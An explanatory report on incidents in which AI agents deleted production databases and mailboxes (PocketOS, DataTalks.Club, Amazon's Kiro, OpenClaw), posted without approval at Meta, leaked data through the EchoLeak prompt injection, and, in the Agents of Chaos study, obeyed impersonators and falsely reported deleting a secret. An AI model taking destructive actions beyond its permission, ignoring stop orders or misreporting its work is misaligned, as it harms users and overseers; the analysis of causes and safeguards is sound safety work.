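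Railway disputes part of this. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that a token can cover a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and that a project token can be restricted to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token-creation page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

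So Crane was wrong that customers could not limit a token by environment, but he seems to have been right that they could not limit one by operation. The tokens on Abdelwahab's list cover different amounts of an account but allow the same operations within it. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production volume. But PocketOS presumably needed to manage the domains of its live service, and a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database. Preventing that would have required a token that could only change domains. Abdelwahab mentions a fourth method with finer permissions, but it is meant for outside applications that a user signs in to through Railway.

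### Why nothing asked for confirmation

Railway already protected against accidental deletion on its website, where users had 48 hours to undo deleting a volume. The agent instead sent a `volumeDelete` request to the API, which took effect immediately.

Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had long relied on this behaviour. A script that installs new software overnight can't click a confirmation button, so the API checked that the token was valid and carried out the request. This was reasonable as long as a person had written the script and decided in advance what it should delete. The agent composed its own request during the task, so no person had decided beforehand what to delete.

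Railway's documentation covered the API route that its chief executive, Jake Cooper, called a "legacy endpoint", and its staff knew how the route behaved. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applies only to the website.

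### Why the backups disappeared too

Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. Crane quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Such backups help if someone damages a few records and wants yesterday's version, but not if the whole volume is deleted, which is when a company most needs a backup. The most recent other copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

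Abdelwahab, however, says that the request caused a "cascading delete", in which deleting one item also deletes the items that depend on it, and that this made the backups *look* unavailable on the website. Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups off-site for every customer, in case of hardware failure or a fire at a data centre. Railway's statements do not make clear whether it restored PocketOS's data from PocketOS's own backups or from these off-site copies.

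Crane could not get to a usable recent copy himself, and for two days he did not know that one existed. The customer in the April 13 thread had asked specifically for any snapshot from Railway's infrastructure, and the employee still said the deletion was permanent. Either support staff could not ordinarily use the disaster backups, or they did not know that the backups could help.

### When the deletion happened and how much came back

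Press reports disagree about several basic facts, and much of the confusion comes from Crane's post. He published it before the recovery, and later articles repeated parts of it as the final outcome. The first-hand accounts support this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, April 24, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume. Within ten minutes, Crane alerts Railway's chief executive on X. |
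| Saturday, April 25 | Rental companies lack records of arriving customers. PocketOS restores the three-month-old copy, and Crane publishes his post. |
| Sunday, April 26 | Cooper contacts Crane, and Railway recovers the data. |
| Tuesday, April 28 | Railway publishes its account. |
| Friday, May 1 | Railway lists the change to API deletions among its product updates. |

The deletion happened on April 24. Crane refers to "yesterday afternoon" and to a Friday, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) gives the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, dates it a day later, apparently by counting from Crane's post.

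OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. Customers were already working again on the old copy, with large gaps, by the time he published, so the complete outage was probably shorter than 30 hours. Nobody has published its exact length. The recent data was missing for longer, about two days.

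PocketOS got that data back. Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data", and Crane announced the recovery in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Chandler's article, published a week later, still describes the three-month-old backup as the final outcome. The deletion still caused harm, because Crane had spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS may also have had to merge those bookings with the recovered database.

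Communication took up most of the two days. Cooper says Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler that much of the delay occurred because a support engineer thought a colleague was already handling the request. Crane's post quotes a reply from Cooper soon after the deletion, saying that it should not have been possible, but later in the post Crane complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. Cooper evidently heard something on Friday, but his 30-minute figure starts from his contact with Crane on Sunday.

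### What Railway changed

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says that volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through its website already did, and gives the PocketOS incident as the reason for the change. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's level of access clearer. He did not announce tokens restricted to particular operations. The new protections are Railway's, although Leib describes them as Cursor's.

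The delay has since confused at least one customer, meirelon, who complained in the support forum thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deleted volumes would not go away. Because the volumes were still there, meirelon thought the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. The reply explained that the deletions had worked and the volumes were in their 48-hour waiting period, with a restoration link sent by email. An agent could easily make the same mistake.

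The change would have saved PocketOS, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes. It would not save a volume if nobody noticed the deletion for three days. It also doesn't cover deletion inside a volume, so an agent with the database owner's password could still run PostgreSQL's `DROP DATABASE` command and leave the disk intact but empty.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. This reply became the most widely quoted part of the story, and Crane presents it as a written confession and as evidence of how the agent failed.

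The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it ran the command. When Crane asked his question, the model received the conversation so far, including the command and news of the damage, and generated a likely answer. Such an answer can correctly repeat what is in the conversation, such as which command the agent ran, but it is not a record of the model's earlier reasoning. The model could have produced much the same apology whatever had led to the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point and adds that AI agents tend to tell users what they want to hear. Crane also asked his question in a way that assumed the agent was at fault.

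The claim about staging may still be true, since it fits the task the agent was working on. The session record from before the deletion would be better evidence, because it could show whether the agent had looked up the volume and what information it received. Crane's post includes the command and the later explanation, but not that record.

In its reply, the agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Read literally, this rule did not cover what the agent did. Crane says that his project also had its own safety rules, so another rule may have applied. But anyone who relies on written rules has to anticipate each kind of dangerous action. A token without permission to delete volumes would have prevented this deletion however the agent interpreted its instructions.

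### Who was responsible

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. He argues that one agent's mistake should never have been able to delete a database, and that Railway's design exposed every customer to the same risk. He accuses Cursor of advertising protections against destructive commands that did not work, and says he was paying for one of the best models available. He accepts little blame for the stored token, saying he would not have kept it if he had known what it could do. In an interview with Leib, he said, "I thought we were protected", and that he would keep using AI every day.

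Railway's statements differ on how much of the fault was its own. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, which puts most of the responsibility on PocketOS and its agent. Abdelwahab concedes more, including the confusing token page and the missing delay, but he also writes that the agent "skipped past" Railway's existing protections. That is a little unfair, because the API had no delay to skip.

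Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either after the recovery. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in December 2025 after a different incident, in which an agent ignored an instruction to stop. That incident involved a mode that is supposed to prevent changes.

Cursor's share of the blame depends partly on whether the agent was set to ask for approval before running shell commands, which Crane does not mention. If PocketOS had turned off approval requests, it had removed the last chance for a person to reject the command. If they were on and the command ran anyway, the failure of Cursor's product was much more serious.

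The case against Railway is stronger than Cooper's description suggests, because Railway had already judged a 48-hour delay worthwhile for deletions made through its website and could add it to the API within days. But PocketOS could also have used a narrower token, kept that token off a machine where an agent worked, or stored recent backups with another company. Any of these might have prevented the deletion or made it much less damaging.

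### DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club also lost a production database in early 2026, though no stray token was involved. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to set up a new website on the same infrastructure as the club's live course platform. He managed that infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. According to Chandler, the agent mistakenly created duplicate resources and, while trying to delete them, also deleted the production database.

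In this case, the agent used access that Grigorev had deliberately given it. Terraform can list planned changes before making them, so a person reading the list can notice that a database is about to be deleted. Grigorev wrote that he had treated planning, applying and destroying as tasks he could delegate, which removed the "last safety layer".

AWS restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for a faster level of support. He then added backups in more places, daily tests that restore them, and settings in both Terraform and AWS that block deletion. These measures protect the data without changing the agent, so they would also guard against his own mistakes.

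### Why these losses came to light quickly

In both cases, the person responsible for the application discovered the deletion by seeing that the application no longer worked. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes of the deletion. The accounts of the SaaStr case do not give the hour of the deletion, but Lemkin was working on the app every day and found the records missing when he returned to it. The accounts do not attribute either discovery to an alert or a review of logs.

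Altered data may be harder to notice than a deleted database. If the PocketOS agent had instead changed the return dates on a few hundred reservations, the software would have kept running, and the errors might have gone unnoticed until a customer came to a rental counter weeks later.

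## Incidents with internal agents at Amazon and Meta

In the incidents at Amazon and Meta, each company employed the engineers, ran the agent and kept the logs. Most of what the public knows comes from employees who spoke to reporters and from short company statements. SaaStr and PocketOS, by contrast, used other companies' platforms, and both sides published their versions of events. At both Amazon and Meta, the harm depended on permissions the company had given an employee.

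### What Kiro did in December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that AWS sells to customers and that Amazon's own engineers also use. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an outage at AWS (GeekWire covers the report and Amazon's response). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", where "environment" roughly means the resources and settings the system ran on. The outage lasted 13 hours.

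In its published reply, Amazon identifies the service as AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, and says the disruption affected one of 39 regions. GeekWire reports that the region is in mainland China. Storage, databases and computing kept working.

Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but does not say how long it lasted. It also says no customer contacted it about the problem, which suggests the harm was small. The interruption could still have lasted 13 hours, since many customers probably check their spending only occasionally.

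Deleting an environment can be a normal repair if engineers can rebuild it from a written description. The commentary newsletter Last Week in AWS says that Kiro deleted and replaced resources through CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds them from such descriptions. Amazon's reply does not mention CloudFormation, so this detail is less certain. If it is correct, the incident resembles the one at DataTalks.Club, where an agent did much the same with Terraform.

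The Financial Times also reported a second disruption, which according to The Decoder involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The disagreement therefore appears to be about which part of the company the event affected.

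### How Kiro got the access

The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push changes, but in this case it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were broader than expected because of a human error. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Amazon similarly said that the engineer was using a role with too much access. An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily.

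It is not clear how the deletion got past the two-person rule. The rule may have covered only changes made through the usual release process, while the engineer's role allowed direct changes to the live system. This would fit with Amazon's introduction of "mandatory peer review for production access" after the incident, which suggests that the engineer had not needed a colleague's approval to get that access. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the new requirement covers access for agents.

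### User error or agent error

Amazon attributes the outage to "user error, not AI error". It argues that the role was misconfigured and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It therefore called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times's sources emphasise the agent's decision. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

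Both explanations can be true. If both descriptions are accurate, the outage required a role that permitted the deletion and an agent that chose to delete. AWS would have refused the request if the role had been narrower, and a more limited repair would also have prevented the outage that day. Amazon's argument shows that another tool or person could have deleted the environment, but not that one would have.

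The real disagreement is therefore about whether the agent's choice was unusual. If an experienced engineer with the same information would also have deleted the environment, "coincidence" is a fair description. If most engineers would have tried something smaller first, the agent added a risk of its own. Several kinds of evidence would help to decide:

- The session record from before the deletion would show what the engineer asked for, whether Kiro proposed the deletion first and whether anyone approved it.
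- The history of the role would show when it became too broad and who else had used it. If engineers had worked with it for months without deleting anything important, it would be harder to blame the role alone.
- The team's written procedures would show whether rebuilding the environment was a recommended repair for this fault.
- Repeated runs of the same version of Kiro, on a copy of the system and from the same point in the session, would show how often it chose deletion.

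The activity log alone would not settle the question, because it does not record the reasons for actions. Outsiders cannot do the repeated runs properly without the session record. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to recreate the incident from public reports. They could not reproduce the deletion, but this does not show that the reports are false.

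A narrower role would prevent another deletion in either case, so the answer matters more when a company decides which repairs an agent may do alone.

### Later changes to Amazon's approval rules

In these replies, Amazon has confirmed only one new approval rule, the peer-review rule at AWS. A second dispute, about Amazon's retail website, followed in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the problems, and only the first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents.

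The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denies this requirement exists. In a second published reply, Amazon says it did not introduce new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

But other reports, based on internal documents, describe a broader change. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of the retail business's most important systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists bypassed authorisation requirements among the causes of the earlier incidents, so the incidents apparently happened partly because engineers could get around existing rules.

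The reset is compatible with Amazon's denial if it applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than one for AI-assisted changes alone, which depends on engineers declaring that they used AI.

Amazon says only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let an engineer's error spread further than it should have. As with Kiro, the weak safeguard explains why the damage was so large, but the bad advice helped cause the error.

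By August 2026, at least one Amazon team was using an agent more cautiously on live systems. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team running Kiro's own servers. The agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls. In one night-time incident, it produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer then decided what to do. This is the team's account of its own work and does not establish how agents operate elsewhere in Amazon.

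### The forum reply at Meta

At Meta, the agent did not change the affected systems itself. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story in March 2026 after seeing internal messages and an incident report. Together with later coverage, its account gives this sequence:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
2. A software engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse the question.
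3. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was supposed to see it.
4. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which was wrong. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* identifies this person, while The Verge refers only to "an employee".
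5. Some engineers gained access to systems that they had no permission to see. For almost two hours, sensitive company and user data was open to employees without authorisation.

Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. The Verge and Engadget do not describe the advice or identify the systems. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report mentions further, unspecified problems that contributed to the exposure, so the wrong answer may have been harmful only because something else was already misconfigured.

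A Meta spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". She said the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks. The agent did not open the data to anyone, but posting on the forum was an action, and the agent took it without approval. If it had shown the answer only to the engineer who asked for it, that engineer would have had a chance to spot the mistake, though they might not have known enough to do so.

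Clayton also said that "no user data was mishandled". This statement does not cover company data, and it is weaker than saying that nobody opened the files. Engadget reports that a source told The Information there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made the data public. An absence of suspicious entries in Meta's logs would be good evidence if the logs recorded every attempt to open the data, but much weaker evidence if they covered only some systems.

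Neither The Verge nor Engadget explains how Meta discovered the exposure. An automatic alert, a routine check or an employee who noticed unfamiliar data could have revealed it. The two hours measure how long the data was accessible, not how long Meta took to detect the problem. The agent's first unusual action, the forum post, came earlier, and neither outlet reports how much time passed before the employee followed its advice. Somebody could have recognised the unapproved post as a problem before any data was exposed.

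### How employees' permissions reached the agents

Kiro used an engineer's permissions directly, as Alice's agent did. A separate, narrower account for the agent would have prevented the deletion even if the engineer's role was misconfigured. In December 2026, AWS previewed separate identities for agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. The product is for AWS customers, so the announcement does not show whether Amazon's internal agents now have their own identities.

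The Meta agent apparently lacked the permission that exposed the data, but it advised an employee who had it. An account with fewer permissions could have stopped the agent from posting on the forum, but it would not have limited what the employee could do after reading the answer. The same is true of the Amazon engineer who relied on the outdated wiki. To limit this kind of harm, a company also has to restrict the changes one employee can make alone, whatever prompted them.

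A second person could have intervened at several points. At Amazon, a colleague could have reviewed the engineer's access to production or the deletion. At Meta, the first engineer could have read the answer before it appeared, and someone responsible for the affected systems could have reviewed the change before it took effect.

Adding a person to the process is not enough if that person simply trusts the agent. According to Clayton, the employee at Meta knew that the answer came from a bot, as shown by a footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. Labelling the answer did not test whether the advice was correct. A reviewer at either company would have needed to know what the change would do, for example from a list of the resources that Kiro was about to delete or of the people who would gain access at Meta.

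### What outsiders can check

Unlike with the PocketOS deletion, no independent party had its own records of the Amazon and Meta incidents. Both companies also have reasons to play down the agent's part. GeekWire notes that Amazon sells agent tools to AWS customers, which makes reports of AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. The employees who spoke to reporters may have had motives too, such as frustration with how quickly management was introducing AI.

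Some facts are fairly secure because both sides accept them. Amazon acknowledges the disruption, the affected service and the excessive permissions, and Meta acknowledges the agent's reply and the exposure. The causes are harder to verify. The Decoder reports that Amazon posted an internal review of the outage, but the company's public reply contains a conclusion but not the session record or the role's history, so readers cannot check whether the agent's choice was reasonable.

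Customers can notice when Cost Explorer stops working, but an internal data exposure may have no visible effect outside the company. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes another exposure at Meta, from a programme that tracked staff. The article relies on internal posts and on employees who were not authorised to speak publicly. Incidents that nobody leaks may never become public, so the known cases cannot show how often agents cause harm inside large companies.

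## Agents with access to email

The agent at Meta caused trouble with a single post that other employees could read. An agent with access to email can send messages to almost anyone and receive them from almost anyone.

Suppose Alice connects an agent to her work email. Her mailbox contains years of private material, such as contracts and salary discussions. Anyone who knows her address can email her, which makes the mailbox an easy route for prompt injection. The agent's messages carry her name, so colleagues are likely to trust them. Many online services also send password reset links by email, so an agent that can read Alice's mail may be able to take over her other accounts, unless they also require something like a code from her phone.

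*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), a software developer's post, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, text from possible attackers and a way to send data out. A mailbox provides all three by design. An agent can also damage a mailbox when no attacker is involved.

### The OpenClaw mailbox deletion

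In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how OpenClaw, an AI assistant she ran on her Mac mini, had started deleting her email without permission. It was not the in-house agent from the forum incident. OpenClaw's commands were for Gmail, and the mailbox may have been personal.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* and *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (Willison, 2026) quote her posts, which support this sequence:

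1. Yue asked the agent to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete". She added, "don't action until I tell you to".
2. The agent searched the inbox, and OpenClaw added the results to the prompt.
3. The inbox was so large that the prompt approached the limit of what the model can take in.
4. OpenClaw replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. According to Yue, her instruction was lost at this point.
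5. The model continued from the shortened conversation, which no longer told it to wait. It began to trash and archive messages in bulk.

Yue had used the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, but that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, in which OpenClaw shortens the conversation. The test therefore could not reveal whether the instruction would survive compaction. Suppose, for illustration, that the model can take in 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) and each email uses 500. A test inbox of 50 emails would use only 25,000 tokens, while in a large inbox the agent would reach the limit after about 400 emails.

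*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents built on OpenClaw, describes two features of the program that can preserve an instruction. OpenClaw inserts certain files into the prompt on every turn, so an instruction in one of them remains even if the summary omits it. It also prompts the agent to save important information to memory before compaction. This works only if the model identifies one short sentence near the start of a long conversation as important.

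The lost instruction may not be the whole explanation. Yue had originally asked only for suggestions, so an agent that had merely lost the instruction to wait should still have produced a list. The summary may also have changed "suggest what to delete" into something like "clean up the inbox", or a different instruction may have encouraged the agent to act. Yue said she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from OpenClaw's files but might have missed one. The text of the summary would help to decide between these explanations.

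Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident and ran it 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. The model never deleted email against the user's instruction, but with 30 runs the true rate of such deletions could still be as high as about 11%. Yue's agent may also have used a different model. So the explanation rests mainly on Yue's account, as does the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1542* (2026).

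### How Yue stopped the agent

Yue noticed the deletions as they happened. Her screenshots, which Willison transcribes, show that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it kept running commands. One command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended its processes.

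The screenshots do not show why her messages had no effect. OpenClaw may have held them until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and carried on. Either way, a chat message could stop the agent only if the agent responded to it, whereas ending the processes worked regardless. Yue could probably also have revoked the agent's access through her Google account without getting to the computer.

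TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says the agent trashed and archived messages, so Yue may have been able to restore them. The reports do not mention whether she did.

Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a new rule to its memory forbidding bulk email operations without explicit approval. A rule in memory should last longer than one in a conversation, but OpenClaw agents can edit their own memory files. The rule also leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. Yue wanted only suggestions, so the agent needed to read her mail but not change it. With a read-only credential, it could have made the same suggestions, and losing the instruction would have done no harm.

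### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The second case is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. An outsider could have made Copilot disclose a company's data by sending an employee one email. Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, discovered the flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Microsoft has since fixed it.

Copilot searches a user's emails and documents for relevant material and adds what it finds to the prompt. An attacker sent an email that looked harmless but contained hidden instructions for Copilot. Once Copilot added the email to the prompt, the model could follow those instructions and collect private information that the user was allowed to read.

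The attacker then had to get the information out of the company. Willison explains that in attacks of this type, the model puts the private data inside a web address that points to the attacker's server. When someone opens the link, the server records the address and the data in it. If the address is that of a picture, displaying the reply can be enough to send the data, because programs often load pictures automatically. Wang and colleagues describe four attacks on AI products that used pictures this way.

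*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that EchoLeak worked without the user clicking anything. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that Copilot concealed where the instructions had come from, so the user could not trace what had happened. An employee might have seen an ordinary answer and had no reason to report it.

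The data at risk potentially included everything Copilot could reach, such as chat histories, Teams conversations and shared documents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The official vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

### What Microsoft fixed and whether anyone was harmed

Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 but found related problems in May. It had completed the fix by June 11, when Aim published its findings. Microsoft made the changes in its own service, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss thought five months was unusually long and attributed the delay partly to the problem being new, since Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain it to them.

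No customer is known to have been harmed. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but it also has the best records. Gruss, whose company benefits from concern about such flaws, also told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of attacks on customers. He added that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations exposed until shortly before the announcement. Because the attack concealed its source, it would be only weak evidence by itself that customers had noticed nothing.

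The fix closed one route by which data could leave, but Gruss argues that the underlying weakness remains as long as agents process trusted instructions and untrusted text together. Researchers have since found other flaws in Copilot. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes SearchLeak, a flaw that attackers could exploit through a specially written web address. It exposed emails and authentication codes, which could help an attacker get into the user's other accounts. Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, says the company has fully mitigated it. Varonis, the security company that found SearchLeak, also discovered another flaw that Microsoft patched in August 2026, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

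### How newer models respond to malicious email

Newer models are much better at ignoring hidden instructions. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the EchoLeak attack, none of the five 2026 models they tested leaked the data, but neither did the older, weaker models they tried afterwards. This result alone is therefore not strong evidence of progress. The rebuilt version may lack something that made the original attack work.

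The researchers also rebuilt twelve prompt-injection attacks on real products, including EchoLeak, and the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The malicious text reached the models in 108 of the 166 sessions with suitable records. The researchers later adjusted eight of the attacks, for example by restoring product details that the original reports had left out. Five of the adjusted attacks then worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and between zero and four worked on each of the five newer models.

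Resisting hidden instructions does not help if the mail software itself is malicious. In another test, the agent sent email through a tool server that secretly added the attacker as a recipient. GPT-5.6-luna used the server in all 30 repeated sessions, and the attacker received every message. This result reflects the server more than the model, since any email sent through it would leak. Companies therefore also need to check the mail tools they connect. Across Wang and colleagues' tests, prompt injection caused less harm than situations without an attacker.

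### The *Agents of Chaos* experiment

EchoLeak depended on hidden text, but people can also ask an agent directly for things they should not have. To study what happens when they do, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, persistent storage and a shell. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights are public, and two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

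Each agent had its own virtual machine, which isolated it from the researchers' computers. It had few restrictions within that machine. It could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and edit its own instructions. Each agent also had an owner, who configured it and was supposed to control it.

Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks in early 2026 and were encouraged to try to break the systems. The resulting paper contains eleven case studies of failures or vulnerabilities and five more cases in which the agents mostly resisted. One of the eleven case studies was carried out after the two weeks.

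### Obeying people other than the owner

The agents often did what a stranger asked if the request did not look obviously harmful.

- Doug and Mira ran shell commands, listed files and transferred data for a researcher who was not their owner. She did not need to explain how this would benefit the owner.
- Ash gave a researcher a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, after he said that he was running out of time. Most had nothing to do with him. When he asked for more, Ash handed over the full text of nine unrelated messages.
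- Jarvis managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, in which the researchers had planted a Social Security number and a bank account number. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number. When someone other than the owner asked for the text of the emails instead, Jarvis disclosed both numbers.

The Jarvis case shows why a rule against revealing secrets may not protect a mailbox. The agent recognised a request for a secret, but did not recognise that sharing an ordinary email containing one would also reveal it. An employee who deals with email every day might make the same mistake, but an agent can easily hand over a hundred messages at once.

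Some researchers impersonated the owner of the agent Ash. One changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the permanent user ID didn't match the owner's and refused. In a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier exchange, Ash accepted the false identity. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files and changed who had administrative access.

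After the two weeks, a researcher used the same impersonation to report a fictitious emergency and accuse a named person of planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts from its own account, without the researcher breaking into the mailbox or forging a message. Within minutes, several recipients were asking her about it.

In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit it, later added new rules. Ash followed them, removing people from the server and trying to make other agents shut down. The rules persisted because Ash kept returning to the link, whereas Yue's instruction was lost when OpenClaw shortened the conversation that contained it.

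The agents refused many requests. One would not forge an email's sender, even after the researcher called it a harmless exercise. An agent named Jarvis declined to alter stored emails directly, although it shared storage with the mail server. When another agent, Doug, warned a third, Mira, that a researcher was testing both of them in the same way, Mira became more cautious. But Shapira and colleagues write that the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively.

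### False reports of completion

One researcher emailed a fictional password to an AI agent named Ash, asked it to keep the password secret and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash offered to reset its entire email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher confirmed twice that it should.

Ash carried out the reset and reported that it had deleted the secret, but the message was still in the mailbox, where the owner could see it through the mail provider's website. Ash had deleted only the local software settings that let it use the account, and the owner had to set these up again. In their discussion, Shapira and colleagues describe this as the deletion of the owner's entire mail server, but their detailed account shows that the server was unaffected.

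The owner easily disproved this report by looking at the mailbox. If he had relied on Ash's message, he would have believed that a sensitive email was gone while anyone with access to the account could still read it. Ash made a similar mistake when another researcher demanded that it forget him. It removed his name from its memory files and said that the record was gone, but the current conversation still contained it.

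### Loops that ran for days

The researchers also tried four times to trap agents in endless activity. In the first attempt, Ash checked its files for changes, waited about three minutes and stopped. In the second, it started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. In the third, Flux mistook its own messages in a conversation for those of another copy of itself, but it resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

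The last attempt lasted much longer. A researcher who did not own the agents told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages and always ask a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, so the cost was probably small. However, the agents also gave themselves new work, including a system for coordinating with each other, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

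The researchers had started the loop deliberately, so the nine days are not a detection time as defined earlier. The idea for the test came from a false alarm. An owner had seen two agents replying to each other repeatedly, assumed from the conversation alone that they were stuck, and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

Email was a simpler way to exhaust resources. A researcher sent more than ten messages with attachments of about 10 MB each, until the mail server stopped working. The agents did not warn the owner that storage was filling up.

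### Limits of the experiment

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate failure rates. The participants were looking for weaknesses, could change their approach after each refusal and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded.

The researchers also had no control group. They did not, for example, send the same requests to agents with fewer permissions or to human assistants, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from the models, OpenClaw or the unusually broad access. The two models cannot be compared fairly either, because their agents had different owners and received different requests.

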